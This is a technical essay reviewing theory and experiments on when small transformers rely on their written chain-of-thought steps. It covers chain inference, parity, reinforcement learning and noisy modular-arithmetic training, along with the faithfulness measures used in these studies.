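The smallest interesting case is a chain A → B → C. Suppose, for example, that A is rain overnight, B is a wet road and C is a late bus, and that it rains on half of all nights.

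| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| Wet road after rain | 0.9 |
| Wet road after a dry night | 0.1 |
| Late bus on a wet road | 0.8 |
| Late bus on a dry road | 0.2 |

Some samples record rain and the road, others the road and the bus, but none record rain and the bus. Because rain affects the bus only through the road, the probability of a late bus after rain is

$$P(C{=}1 \mid A{=}1) = 0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$$

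A learner can work this out by going through B. If it instead estimates C directly from A, it has no samples that include both A and C, so its best estimate is the overall frequency of late buses, 0.5.

Prystawski and colleagues prove that the indirect estimate is better even if the learner's estimates for neighbouring pairs are imperfect. Their ideal learner $q$ minimises $H(p,q) + H(u,q)$, where $H$ is the cross-entropy, a measure of mismatch, $p$ is the distribution of the training data and $u$ is the uniform distribution. The second term pulls every estimate towards a uniform guess. The learner's estimates for neighbouring pairs therefore lie between the truth and that guess, while its estimates for pairs that never appear together equal the guess.

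Suppose the learner's estimates are 80% truth and 20% uniform guess. It puts the chance of a wet road after rain at 0.82, and the chance of a late bus at 0.74 on a wet road and 0.26 on a dry one. Going through B gives 0.82 × 0.74 + 0.18 × 0.26 ≈ 0.65, which is much closer to the true value of 0.74 than the direct estimate of 0.5. In general, if $\lambda$ is the product of the weights on the truth along the chain (here 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64), the error of the indirect estimate is $1-\lambda$ times that of the direct one. The advantage shrinks with distance, since ten links with a weight of 0.8 give a $\lambda$ of only 0.11. The proof covers chains of any length, but it assumes that samples contain only adjacent pairs and that the rows and columns of each table of conditional probabilities sum to 1.

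A language model in this setting draws a value for B at random from its own estimate and then predicts C, rather than writing out the sum. It writes "B=1" or "B=0" as though the guess were a fact. In the example, 82% of traces would contain "B=1" and lead to 0.74, and the rest would contain "B=0" and lead to 0.26. Only the average over many traces is 0.65.

### Transformers trained on neighbourhoods

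Prystawski and colleagues generated networks of 100 binary variables and kept the ten with the strongest relations between distant variables. They trained a transformer of about 33 million parameters from scratch on a million samples from each network. Each sample contained one variable and its neighbours up to a random distance, with a fifth of the variables dropped at random. In each network, they chose 25 pairs of related but non-adjacent variables and never showed both variables of a pair in the same sample. The test was to estimate one variable of such a pair from the other.

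The models answered these questions directly, after a trace in which they filled in values for intermediate variables that the experimenters had chosen, or after a trace in which they chose the variables themselves. Both kinds of trace gave significantly better estimates than direct answers, and the models' own choice of variables worked about as well as the experimenters'. Writing values for irrelevant variables did not help. There was also no benefit when the neighbourhoods came from a different network, so that variables in the same sample had little to do with each other, and no substantial benefit when samples contained almost all variables.

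These estimates were averages over ten traces. With only one or two traces, the error was larger than for direct answers, because a single wrong guess at an intermediate value can mislead the model. Models that wrote steps reached their final accuracy after about 200 million tokens of local data, while a model that answered directly needed about 650 million tokens of full samples to match this, even though its samples included the test pairs.

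The experiment explains why steps help with unfamiliar combinations, but the same models could answer many other questions without steps. Their direct answers had a mean squared error of only 0.003 to 0.004 for related pairs that appeared together in training. If a model wrote steps before such an answer, a researcher could not tell from the answer's accuracy whether the model had used them.

Even on the test pairs, the models may have been able to infer something about the target without writing intermediate steps. According to Prystawski and colleagues, transformers tend to answer with the target's overall frequency for pairs they never saw together. When models were trained with the wrong neighbourhoods, their direct answers were close to that frequency, at a mean squared distance of 0.02 to 0.03. But with the right neighbourhoods the distance was about 0.115, as large as for pairs that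 the models had seen together and estimated well. This suggests that the networks had learned to connect some distant variables internally, though less accurately than when they wrote out the steps. About 30% of the traces written by the models trained with the right neighbourhoods did not capture all of the first variable's influence on the second, yet accuracy hardly suffered. The first variable was still in the prompt, so the network may have taken the missing information from there.

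### Parity with correct steps in the training data

In the parity problem, the training data does contain direct evidence, but training can hardly use it. Each input is a row of $n$ bits, and the same $k$ secret positions count for every input. The answer is 1 if an odd number of the bits in those positions are 1, and 0 otherwise. *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives a five-bit example in which positions 1, 2 and 4 count. For the input 0 1 0 1 0, the trace is "0, 1", the running parity after the first and second secret bits, and the answer is 0.

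One transformer layer is deep enough to represent the parity of a secret set of input bits, but the set is hard to learn. If it contains more than one bit, no single input bit correlates with the answer, and neither does any combination that leaves out a secret bit. Training therefore gets almost no signal until it has found the whole set. Writing out the running parity after each secret bit lets training find the secret positions separately, because once the current parity is known, exactly one input bit correlates with the next parity.

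Wen and colleagues prove that networks of limited size, trained with a fixed number of passes over the data, need a number of samples exponential in $k$ to learn without steps. With steps, the number is almost proportional to $n$. In experiments with 100 input bits, a one-layer model without steps had not learned after ten million samples when $k$ was 4 or more, while the same model with steps learned every set they tried, up to $k=100$.

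The proof also shows that, at each step, the trained network puts almost all its attention on the next secret bit and combines that bit with the parity it has just written. The trace is therefore an accurate record of the computation, at least in the proof's simplified one-layer network. Because the training data contained a correct trace for every problem, the result explains why a model learns easily from supplied steps, but it doesn't explain why a model would start writing steps on its own.

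*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) examines how much of this supervision is necessary. In the paper, a one-layer transformer runs repeatedly on its own output to combine the secret bits in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on. On 64-bit inputs with 32 secret bits, a model that received feedback only on the final answer never did better than guessing, although it had room for every intermediate result. Another model received feedback on each step but had to build on its own earlier outputs. It got better at the steps, but its errors accumulated and its final answer never improved.

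Two versions succeeded, and both compared every step with the reference trace. One received the correct earlier steps during training, a method called teacher forcing, and in theory needs only one weight update. The other used a filter that blocked later steps until the earlier ones had become informative, and in theory needs $\log_2 k$ updates.

Models can learn to answer without intermediate steps, though with difficulty. Wen and colleagues also trained models without steps on the same 10,000 examples up to 1,000 times, with 20 input bits and $k=6$. Almost all of them reached perfect accuracy on new inputs, while training with steps took five passes. The 10,000 examples are about 1% of the possible inputs, so the models had not just memorised the answers. A network trained enough on one kind of problem might therefore be able to compute the answer directly, even if it also learned to write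 correct steps.

### How a reward can lengthen answers

Developers of reasoning models also use reinforcement learning, often rewarding correct final answers. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) studies this on a version of parity in which every bit counts. In the training data, a share $p$ of the examples contains all the running parities, and the rest contain only the answer. A transformer trained on this mixture learns the long examples quickly but not the short ones. It writes a long, correct response with probability $p$ and otherwise guesses, so its accuracy is $(1+p)/2$.

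However, if the model always outputs its most probable next token, it does no better than guessing when $p$ is below about 1/3. A simple calculation gives the same threshold. A long response starts with the first input bit, and half of the short guesses equal that bit. After writing it, the model can stop, with weight $(1-p)/2$, or continue, with weight $p$, so continuing is more probable only if $p > 1/3$.

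Reinforcement learning changes this balance. Take $p = 0.25$ and repeatedly train the model on its own correct responses. Out of 100 responses, 25 are long and correct, and about 37.5 of the 75 short guesses are correct by luck, so long responses make up 40% of the correct ones. If the model adopts this proportion after each round, the odds of a long response double every time, and the share of long responses rises from 40% to 57% and then 73%.

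Tsilivis and colleagues observed this shift on 50-bit inputs with $p=0.25$. After a small amount of reinforcement learning, accuracy rose from chance to 100% and response length grew from 1 token to 50. Rewarding the final answer was enough for most of the algorithms and settings they tried. Their proof, however, covers a simpler model and a reward that checks the whole trace.

The same calculation applies to easier tasks. If long responses are correct with probability $r_L$ and short ones with probability $r_S$, each round multiplies the odds of a long response by $r_L/r_S$. In the parity task this ratio is 2. If the model could answer just as well without steps, the ratio would be 1, and the reward would neither favour steps nor penalise a model that already wrote them without using them.

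### Reward for reaching the right end

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) removes the worked examples as well. Its task has two separate chains of $n$ vertices each, such as 3 → 7 → 1 → 5 and 8 → 2 → 6 → 4. The prompt lists all the arrows in arbitrary order, followed by a starting vertex. The model writes vertices until it reaches the end of either chain. It gets a reward of 1 if that chain contains the starting vertex and 0 otherwise. From vertex 7, the efficient trace is "1, 5". If the usual conjecture about shallow circuits holds, no transformer of fixed depth can answer without writing intermediate vertices for all chain lengths.

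An inefficient trace can also earn a high reward. A model that steps mostly backwards, occasionally forwards and almost never onto the other chain would wander for a very long time but nearly always finish at the right end.

Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that training can nevertheless lead to the efficient solution if the data includes easy examples. If a share $c$ of the training examples start within some fixed distance of the end, then after a training time of order $n^2/(c\varepsilon^2)$ the model takes the next step along the chain with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, even from starting points much further away than those in training. (The proof also requires all other examples to be hard, which they consider an artefact of the proof.) But if every example starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the model's behaviour barely changes for a time exponential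 in $n$.

The proof treats the trace as a random walk. Let $h$ be the probability that the walk makes a long jump, one that changes its distance from the end by two or more, and let $\bar S$ be the probability of success if it never does. After such a jump, both ends are equally likely by symmetry, so the overall probability of success is

$$S = (1-h)\,\bar S + \tfrac{1}{2}h$$

Distant starting points give training practically no signal. Suppose an untrained model steps forward with probability 0.6 and otherwise jumps to a random vertex. From three steps away, it arrives without jumping 22% of the time and succeeds 61% of the time. From thirty steps away, it arrives without jumping about twice in ten million attempts, so it succeeds about half the time, as it would by chance. Raising the 0.6 slightly has a clear effect on the success rate in the first case and practically none in the second.

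The proof's assumptions matter more for faithfulness than its conclusion. The network has one layer and starts with a weak bias toward forward steps. Some of its weights are fixed and pass on information about arrows but not about earlier vertices, so its next token depends only on the last vertex it wrote and the list of arrows. Once the first step is written, the starting vertex can affect the answer only through the trace. The proof therefore shows that a reward can teach a network to follow the chain step by step when it can't take a shortcut from the starting vertex, but not whether a trained network would still rely on the written steps if it could also take the shortcut.

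In experiments without most of these restrictions, one-layer models solved 100%, 100% and 99.3% of the problems with chains of 4, 8 and 12 vertices, and followed the chain step by step in 100%, 99.3% and 94.2% of them. On the longest chains, they therefore solved about 5% of the problems without a proper step-by-step walk. Models trained only on examples within four steps of the end of a 12-vertex chain solved every test problem by walking the chain, up to the maximum of eleven steps.

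### The same condition in pretrained models

Ran-Milo and colleagues then trained two small general-purpose language models on a harder task. Each problem is a shuffled list of equations in which every variable is 0 or 1 and depends on up to two others, and the model must find the value of one variable. The models were rewarded for the correct answer and the required format. They were trained either only on the hardest problems or on a mixture of difficulties, and tested on the hardest.

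| Training problems | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Only the hardest (level 15) | 52.9% | 50.2% |
| Levels 1 to 15 | 96.2% | 99.3% |
| Levels 1 to 10 | 91.6% | 98.6% |

Qwen reached 96.8% accuracy when it trained on difficulty levels 5, 10 and 15, but only 52.9% when it trained on levels 13, 14 and 15. A guess is right half the time, so training on hard problems alone achieved almost nothing. Variety doesn't explain the difference, since both training sets had three levels. Models trained only on very simple problems also failed on the hardest ones.

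Ran-Milo and colleagues found a similar but weaker effect in a 100-million-parameter model pretrained on synthetic arithmetic problems with traces of up to about ten operations. On test problems with 20 operations, the model solved 43.15% after reinforcement learning on problems of that length alone and 84.77% after reinforcement learning on a mixture of 10 to 20 operations. A problem counted as solved if at least one of 128 attempts was correct, so these figures measure whether the model can find the answer at all, not how reliably it does so.

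To find out how Qwen solved the equations, Ran-Milo and colleagues used a version of the task in which the relevant variables form a single chain. They had another language model, GPT-5.1, read 100 correct solutions, and it judged that 98 traced the chain back from the target and then calculated forwards. This describes the form of the traces but doesn't establish what produced the answers. One published solution to the branching version starts from the known value and works forwards, looking up other variables only when one is missing. The text shows the calculations but mostly omits how the model chose which equation to use next, so at least that part of the work happened inside the network.

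The easy problems that make learning possible may also be ones a deep model can solve without using its trace. The one-layer network in the proof can't skip steps, but Qwen and Llama have many layers, and problems at the lowest difficulty levels require only a few dependent operations. On these problems, the reward is the same whether the model reads its answer from the steps or computes it directly from the equations.

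## Experiments with small transformers trained on noisy arithmetic

Theory does not clearly predict whether a network will use its written steps when it could solve a problem equally well without them. Wang and colleagues trained small transformers on such a problem, put random errors into the training data, and measured how the errors affected whether the models used the steps.

### The task and its two kinds of error

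Each training example is a line of 11 tokens:

$$a \times b - c \;\rightarrow\; d - c \;\rightarrow\; o$$

The question is on the left, the middle step replaces $a \times b$ with its value $d$, and $o$ is the answer. All arithmetic is modulo 97, so each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 97. The example 7 × 8 − 6 → 56 − 6 → 50 is the same in ordinary arithmetic, but 12 × 20 is 46, because 240 = 2 × 97 + 46.

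The generator draws $a$, $b$ and $c$ at random, computes the correct step and answer, and then adds errors. With probability $\varepsilon_1$ it puts random numbers into the question, and with probability $\varepsilon_2$ it does so in the step. It never changes the answer. A training example might therefore be 7 × 8 − 6 → 31 − 6 → 50, where only the question leads to the answer, or 7 × 80 − 6 → 56 − 6 → 50, where only the step does. Corrupting both the question and the step lets the experimenter set the reliability of each separately.

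The standard network has three layers, two attention heads per layer and vectors of 128 numbers. It trained on 2,000,000 examples, learning to predict each token after the first arrow, which covers the step and the answer. A training run takes about 50 minutes on one GPU. Only about 913,000 questions are possible, so most test questions probably appeared in training too. But the network has roughly 600,000 weights, so it is unlikely to have stored the answers one by one.

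### Four measures of unfaithfulness

Wang and colleagues use two measures that only compare the network's output with the reference trace, and two that require altering the step. For test question $Q_i$, let $T_i$ and $A_i$ be the correct step and answer, $\hat T_i$ and $\hat A_i$ the step and answer the network generates, and $\tilde T_i$ a step the experimenter has altered.

The reasoning inconsistency ratios count correct answers that follow wrong steps:

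$$\mathrm{RIR}_1 = \frac{\#\{\hat T_i \neq T_i,\ \hat A_i = A_i\}}{\#\{\hat T_i \neq T_i\}} \qquad \mathrm{RIR}_2 = \frac{\#\{\hat T_i \neq T_i,\ \hat A_i = A_i\}}{\#\{\hat A_i = A_i\}}$$

RIR1 is the share of wrong steps that come before a correct answer, and RIR2 is the share of correct answers that come after a wrong step. Both are high if the network gets its answers from somewhere other than the step.

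Interventional distribution sensitivity (IDS) is the average change in the network's answer probabilities when the experimenter alters the step:

$$\mathrm{IDS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid Q_i, \hat T_i)\,\big\|\,p(\cdot \mid Q_i, \tilde T_i)\big)$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and has no upper limit. The interventional non-flip rate (INR) looks only at the most probable answer and gives the share of questions for which it stays the same:

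$$\mathrm{INR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_a p(a \mid Q_i, \hat T_i) = \arg\max_a p(a \mid Q_i, \tilde T_i)\Big]$$

A stepwise network has a high IDS and an INR near 0, while a skip-step network has an IDS of 0 and an INR of 1.

### A made-up generator with two routes

An invented example, not from Wang and colleagues, shows how the measures relate. A program writes a wrong value for $d$ in 10% of its traces and always copies $c$ correctly, so a wrong step always leads to a wrong value. For each problem, it randomly chooses whether to compute the answer from the step (30% of problems) or from the question (70%), and altering the step doesn't change that choice.

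The program is right whenever the step is right and in 70% of the remaining cases, so its accuracy is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.97. RIR1 is 0.70, and RIR2 is 0.07/0.97 ≈ 0.072. To get the INR, the experimenter replaces both numbers in the step with random ones. The answer stays the same for the 70% of problems on which the program ignores the step and, by chance, for one in 97 of the others, so the INR is 0.7 + 0.3/97 ≈ 0.703.

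| Wrong steps | Answers from the step | Accuracy | RIR1 | RIR2 | INR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.100 | 1.000 |
| 10% | 30% | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.072 | 0.703 |
| 10% | all | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.000 | 0.010 |
| none | none | 1.00 | undefined | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| none | 30% | 1.00 | undefined | 0.000 | 0.703 |
| none | all | 1.00 | undefined | 0.000 | 0.010 |

In the lower half of the table, the program makes no mistakes, so accuracy is 1 whatever the mix of routes. RIR1 is undefined (0/0) and RIR2 is always 0, so only the intervention reveals the mix.

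The upper half shows a weakness of RIR2, which can't exceed 0.1 here because only a tenth of the steps are wrong. To compare RIR2 across noise levels, Wang and colleagues therefore divide it by the share of wrong steps, which gives 0.72 in the middle case.

INR has a different weakness because it depends only on the network's most probable answer. Suppose a network mixes the routes within every problem, giving 70% probability to the question's answer and 30% to the step's answer whenever they differ. Sampling answers from this network gives the same accuracy and RIR1 as the program. But its most probable answer always comes from the question, so its INR is 1, as if the step had no influence. IDS does detect the influence, because replacing a correct step with a wrong one lowers the probability of the right answer from 1 to 0.7, a divergence of $\ln(1/0.7) \approx 0.36$.

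### A threshold in the noise

Wang and colleagues found that a network trained on error-free data was entirely stepwise, although both routes fit such data equally well. Its INR was 0 and its IDS was 24.7, which roughly means that altering the step cut the probability of the original answer to two in a hundred billion.

They attribute this to simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient-based training to find simple functions before complicated ones. Subtracting $c$ from $d$ is easier than multiplying and then subtracting, so the network learns to read the step first, and on clean data the remaining error does not push it to learn anything else. The same tendency can also do harm. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) reports that when random bit flips corrupt the inputs, transformers can settle on a function simpler than the true one.

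Wang and colleagues then trained networks at four levels of question noise, from 0.01 to 0.5, and six levels of step noise, from 0 to 0.7. At each level of question noise, the networks kept some stepwise reasoning until the step noise passed a threshold, beyond which INR and RIR2 rose sharply. The threshold was somewhat higher than the question noise, so the networks kept using the step even when it was slightly less reliable than the question, which is expected if the step is also easier to use. The networks relied more on the step when the question was noisier, because skipping the step no longer improved their predictions much.

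To test the explanation, the experimenters made the first operation harder. The question became $(a+b) \times c - d$, and the network had to do the addition and the multiplication in a single written step before the final subtraction. They also reduced the modulus to 29, which keeps the number of possible questions at about 700,000. Networks trained on this version began to use skip-step reasoning only at higher levels of step noise. This fits the idea that networks are less likely to use the direct route when it is harder to learn. It also agrees with the argument from necessity, which predicts no skipping once the direct route is too hard for the network.

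A network might also rely on the step only because it is closer to the answer. To rule this out, Wang and colleagues trained a network on error-free lines in the order $d - c \rightarrow a \times b - c \rightarrow o$. Changing $d - c$ still changed the answer, with an IDS of 26.0, so the network relied on the easier expression in either position.

In this reversed format, RIR1 rose from 0 to 1.00 and RIR2 from 0 to 0.99. (The paper's text reverses the direction of the change, but its explanation fits the table.) RIR2 is so high because many different steps are correct. For any $d$ other than 0, 96 pairs of numbers have the product $d$, and the input doesn't determine which pair the generator used, so the network will write a different pair about 99% of the time. If the reference is 7 × 8 − 6 and the network writes 14 × 4 − 6, the measure counts a wrong step, although the two expressions are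 equal. The ratios therefore work only for formats with exactly one correct step, which seriously limits their use on ordinary language.

### Stepwise, mixed, skip-step

The threshold applies to networks at the end of training. Wang and colleagues also followed individual networks over 62,500 training steps. With 1% noise in the question and 10% in the reasoning step, the network went through four phases.

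| Phase | What the network does | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Learns where the operators and arrows go, within about 1,000 training steps | low |
| Stepwise | Computes the answer from the step | about 90% |
| Mixed | Is confident if question and step agree, and nearly undecided among all 97 numbers if they don't | about 90% |
| Skip-step | Computes the answer from the question | about 99% |

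The last row shows that a three-layer network can multiply and subtract in one pass, so the trace was never necessary for this task. The network used the trace early in training only because that was easier to learn.

The later phases depend on whether the question or the step is noisier. With 10% noise in both, the network was still in the mixed phase when training ended. With 10% in the question and 1% in the step, it settled on stepwise reasoning. Wang and colleagues conclude that longer training on supplied traces may reduce faithfulness. Their results support this for traces that are noisier than the questions, but when the questions were noisier, further training brought the network closer to stepwise reasoning.

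The phases recurred with moduli of 83 and 113 and with brackets around the multiplication, but their timing was irregular. Three training sets that differed only in the random seed produced different transition times and sometimes a different final phase. A five-layer network with modulus 97 fell to a low INR and was back at 1 between 5,000 and 10,000 training steps, far sooner than the three-layer network. The mixed phase was barely visible until the experimenters enlarged the task by raising the modulus to 113. If this trend continues in larger models, a large model trained on problems that are easy for it might pass through the stepwise phase too quickly for anyone to notice.

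### Which source is right when they conflict

The mixed phase is strange because a network that detects a conflict between the question and the step could answer much more accurately than it does in this phase. If we ignore the rare cases in which a random number happens to be right, a conflict means that only the step is wrong, with probability $(1-\varepsilon_1)\varepsilon_2$, only the question is wrong, with probability $\varepsilon_1(1-\varepsilon_2)$, or both are wrong, with probability $\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_2$. For $\varepsilon_1 = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon_2 = 0.1$, these probabilities are 0.099, 0.009 and 0.001, so the question is right in 0.099/0.109 ≈ 91% of conflicts.

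| Question noise, step noise | Question right | Step right | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.1 | 91% | 8% | 1% |
| 0.1, 0.1 | 47% | 47% | 5% |
| 0.1, 0.01 | 8% | 91% | 1% |

With noise of 0.01 and 0.1, a network that had compared both values should put most of its probability on the answer implied by the question. With equal noise, it should split most of its probability equally between two numbers. A uniform output gives each of the 97 numbers a probability of about 1%, which is far from the best prediction in both cases. Even with equal noise, the best prediction is only about as uncertain as a choice among three equally likely answers.

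We can still see why training would pass through such a phase at the first setting. The loss on the answer is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct number. The table shows the average loss for an ideal version of each mode. The two pure modes have well-calibrated confidence, and the mixed mode gives an exactly uniform output in every conflict.

| Mode | Loss at 0.01, 0.1 | Loss at 0.1, 0.1 |
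|---|---|---|
| Stepwise | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Mixed, uniform in conflicts | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Skip-step | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| Best possible | 0.04 | 0.21 |

A stepwise network can assign at most 90% probability to an answer, whereas a mixed network can assign nearly 100% in the 89% of cases where the sources agree. This lowers the loss from 0.78 to 0.50 without changing accuracy. Wang and colleagues observed this pattern. The loss fell steadily, most sharply at the transitions between phases. Accuracy was flat through the mixed phase, while the entropy of the predictions, a measure of their uncertainty, temporarily rose.

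The numbers don't fit as well at equal noise. A network with an exactly uniform output in conflicts would have a higher loss than a plain stepwise one, so training with a steadily falling loss is unlikely to have led to it. The output was probably somewhere between uniform and an even split between the two answers. The method of assigning phases would not reveal the difference. Wang and colleagues classify a network by whether its output is closest to the step's answer, the question's answer or a uniform distribution. An even split is very far from either answer in KL divergence, because a prediction of one answer gives the other no probability, so it would count as closest to uniform.

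They give two explanations for why the equal-noise network stays in the mixed phase. In the main text, they attribute this to the low loss from combining both sources. In the appendix, they report that the network did not reach the best possible distribution and suggest that it was stuck at a poor point in the loss landscape. The calculation supports the appendix's explanation, since a network that combined the sources well would have a loss of 0.21, and its predictions would not look spread across 97 numbers.

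The final phase isn't purely skip-step either, because the network's confidence still depends on the step. With noise of 0.01 and 0.1, Wang and colleagues found that the network's output converged to the best possible distribution. In that distribution, the most probable answer always comes from the question, so INR is 1, but the network's confidence drops from nearly 100% to 91% when an experimenter replaces a correct step with a wrong one.

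### Whether the network verifies itself

Wang and colleagues call the behaviour in the mixed phase implicit self-verification. They looked for internal signs of it by comparing lines in which the question and step agree with lines in which the two conflict. For each line they took the largest number in the final layer's vector at the answer position, and averaged the absolute difference between the two kinds of line. This difference rose sharply in the mixed phase and fell as the network moved to skip-step reasoning. A similar measure of the attention scores rose and fell in the same way.

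The network's outputs already show that it responds differently to agreement and conflict, so some internal difference has to exist. The measures locate it in time but don't show that it causes the uncertainty. (Because the hidden-state measure takes an absolute difference for each pair, it would also be above zero for two arbitrary lines without any conflict. Its change over training is more informative than its size.)

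A network could also produce this behaviour without comparing the two answers. Suppose each route independently makes its own answer 20 times as likely as any other number, and the two factors multiply. If the routes agree, their answer becomes 400 times as likely as any other, so its probability is 400/496 ≈ 81%. If they disagree, each of the two answers gets 20/135 ≈ 15% and the other 95 numbers share the remaining 70%, so the network is confident only when the routes agree. Agreement would probably also produce larger activations, because both routes contribute to the same number.

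"Verification" suggests more than the network does. Someone who checks a calculation and finds a conflict will usually work out which part is wrong, or at least rely on the more trustworthy part. In the mixed phase, the network does neither, although relying on the question would give the right answer 91% of the time. It also can't correct the step, because the format has no place for a correction. "Conflict detection" seems a better name, though even that may suggest too much if the network simply adds up the votes.

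The mixed phase complicates measuring faithfulness. Suppose a network in this phase has written 7 × 8 − 6 → 56 − 6 and would answer 50. If an experimenter changes the step to 57 − 6, the question still gives 50 but the step gives 51. The network's output distribution therefore becomes nearly uniform, and its most probable answer might be 12 or 83. INR counts this change of answer as reliance on the step, but a stepwise network would have answered 51.

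IDS doesn't clearly separate the two cases either. For a question with a correct written step, the divergence would be about 6.1 for a well-calibrated stepwise network at 10% step noise and about 4.6 for a network that goes from certainty to a uniform distribution. Showing stepwise reasoning requires checking that the new answer is the one the altered step implies, which is easy with a generator. Studies of larger models that count any change in the answer as dependence on the trace call for more caution.

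### Questions that give the answer away

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues gave the network a chance to skip the step even at low noise. The modulus was 38, which, unlike 97, is not prime. A typical line was $(a-b) \times c \rightarrow d \times c \rightarrow o$, with a plus sign replacing the minus half the time. They counted a question as having a shortcut if $c$ was 0, 2 or 19, because the answer is then likely to be 0 whatever $d$ is.

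This is only partly true. If $c$ is 0, the answer is always 0, and if $c$ is 19, it is 0 whenever $d$ is even. But if $c$ is 2, the answer is 0 only when $d$ is 0 or 19, about 5% of cases. Knowing in advance that $c$ is 2, we can conclude only that the answer is even.

They compared 1,000 questions that had a shortcut with 1,000 ordinary ones, again with noise of 0.01 and 0.1. The main text says that INR was consistently lower on the shortcut questions, but "lower" is almost certainly a slip for "higher". The text interprets the result as more skip-step reasoning, and by their own definition a lower INR would indicate less. The caption of the plot also treats a large INR as the sign of unfaithfulness and says that shortcuts undermine faithfulness. The appendix reports that RIR1 was higher and IDS lower on the shortcut questions, both of which also point to more skipping.

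But even a higher INR would be weak evidence here. Suppose a perfectly stepwise network reads the step $d \times c$ and multiplies. If the experimenter changes only $d$ and $c$ is 0, the answer stays at 0 because the new product is also 0. If $c$ is 19, the answer stays the same about half the time. Averaged over the three shortcut values, this network would have an INR of 0.50, compared with 0.05 on ordinary questions. Its RIR1 would also be higher, since a wrong $d$ often still leads to the right answer, and its IDS would be lower, so all the reported differences could arise without any skipping.

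The effect would be much smaller if the intervention also changed the $c$ in the step. It would be better to compare each answer with the one the altered step implies, and to exclude alterations that don't change the implied answer.

Wang and colleagues see these shortcuts as analogous to the cues in hint tests, such as a professor's opinion. The analogy is loose because a factor of 0 is a valid mathematical reason for an answer of 0, while a professor's opinion is not part of the calculation.

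### Earlier work on noisy traces

In *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, Havrilla and Iyer (2024) studied noisy traces to learn how carefully developers need to filter training data. They fine-tuned Pythia-410m, a pretrained language model with 410 million parameters, on sets of 20,000 arithmetic problems with traces that recorded every operation of an algorithm taught in school.

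They distinguished static noise, which a program adds after computing the whole trace, from dynamic noise, which it adds during the computation so that the error carries into later lines. In the running example, static noise might produce "7 × 8 = 31, 56 − 6 = 50" and dynamic noise "7 × 8 = 31, 31 − 6 = 25".

Static noise did surprisingly little damage. The model learned to add numbers of up to ten digits perfectly even when 70% of the digits in every training trace were wrong, and failed only at 90%. With dynamic noise, accuracy collapsed on all tasks once the noise intensity exceeded 0.5. Havrilla and Iyer suggest that the model attends to several earlier steps, so that no single wrong digit matters much. This would not work with dynamic noise, which corrupts everything after the error.

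Havrilla and Iyer measured only accuracy. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, accuracy rose from 90% to 99% while the network stopped following its trace, so resistance to noise is compatible with a loss of faithfulness. Havrilla and Iyer's hypothesis implies that the model relies less on each individual step. Their model could also do without a trace to some extent, since it still added correctly 91% of the time when they deleted every line of the traces. Accuracy was lower, at about 60%, when they deleted 75% of the lines, apparently because the traces then took too many different forms.

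The errors in Wang and colleagues' training data are static, meaning that the answer stays correct whatever happens to the step, so they reward a network for ignoring the step. Dynamic noise, which carries the error through to the answer, should have the opposite effect. In "7 × 8 = 31, 31 − 6 = 25", the answer follows from the written step and not from the question, so a network has to read the step to predict the answer. Training on such data should make a network less accurate but more reliant on its trace, though neither group tested this. The effect matters for any comparison with real training data, because people who make a mistake in a calculation usually carry it forward.

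Later studies of noise have also reported models' accuracy but not whether the models relied on their written steps. In *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training*, Yao, Ren and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch to combine pairs of facts about 2,000 invented entities. They found that training with written intermediate entities still helped with new combinations when some of the written steps were wrong, as long as the noise was not too high.

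Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned two pretrained models on 30,000 mathematics solutions and damaged one step in up to half of them, either by deleting it or by changing its number. They then tested the models on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems:

| Model | Accuracy, clean solutions | Accuracy, half damaged | Trained without steps |
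|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 39.1% | 37.7% | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 79.2% | 75.7% | 19.4% |

The last column suggests that these models needed written steps for most of the problems they solved, so they can't have ignored their traces entirely. But the damage was static and limited to one step, and the surrounding lines often contain enough information to continue correctly. Training on such solutions could teach a model to ignore a wrong number and work out the right one from other lines. If so, changing one number in its trace would show low reliance on that number, even though the model depends on the trace as a whole. A format with only one step can't distinguish low reliance on a single number from low reliance on the whole trace.

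### From one step to trained reasoning models

Wang and colleagues studied only single-step traces, trained their networks only to predict the next token, and did not apply their measures to large language models. They leave reinforcement learning and larger models to future work, and say that their conclusions need much wider testing before anyone bases decisions on them.

Part of their result probably carries over to language models. A network trained to predict text will use whichever source best predicts the answer, allowing for how hard each source is to use. In collections of worked problems, the question is usually correct and the steps contain mistakes, gaps and unexplained jumps, which resembles low question noise and higher step noise. But the size of the threshold is specific to uniform random errors in modular arithmetic.

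Reinforcement learning could change the outcome in either direction. Tsilivis and colleagues also added noise to the final answers in their parity data, at rates of 0.1 and 0.2, before training with rewards. The noise affected where reinforcement learning started but hardly changed how much of this training the network needed. The researchers did not test whether the network used its steps.

The odds calculation that explained the growth of long responses in their work can be roughly applied to arithmetic. Suppose a network has learned from traces in which 10% of the steps are wrong and now writes wrong steps equally often, while the questions are all correct. Skip-step answers are then right nearly every time and stepwise answers 90% of the time, so each round of training on correct responses multiplies the odds of skip-step reasoning by about 1.1. But when the network answers stepwise,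 the same reward also favours traces with correct steps. If the steps become reliable before the network has stopped using them, the multiplier falls to 1 and training no longer favours skipping.

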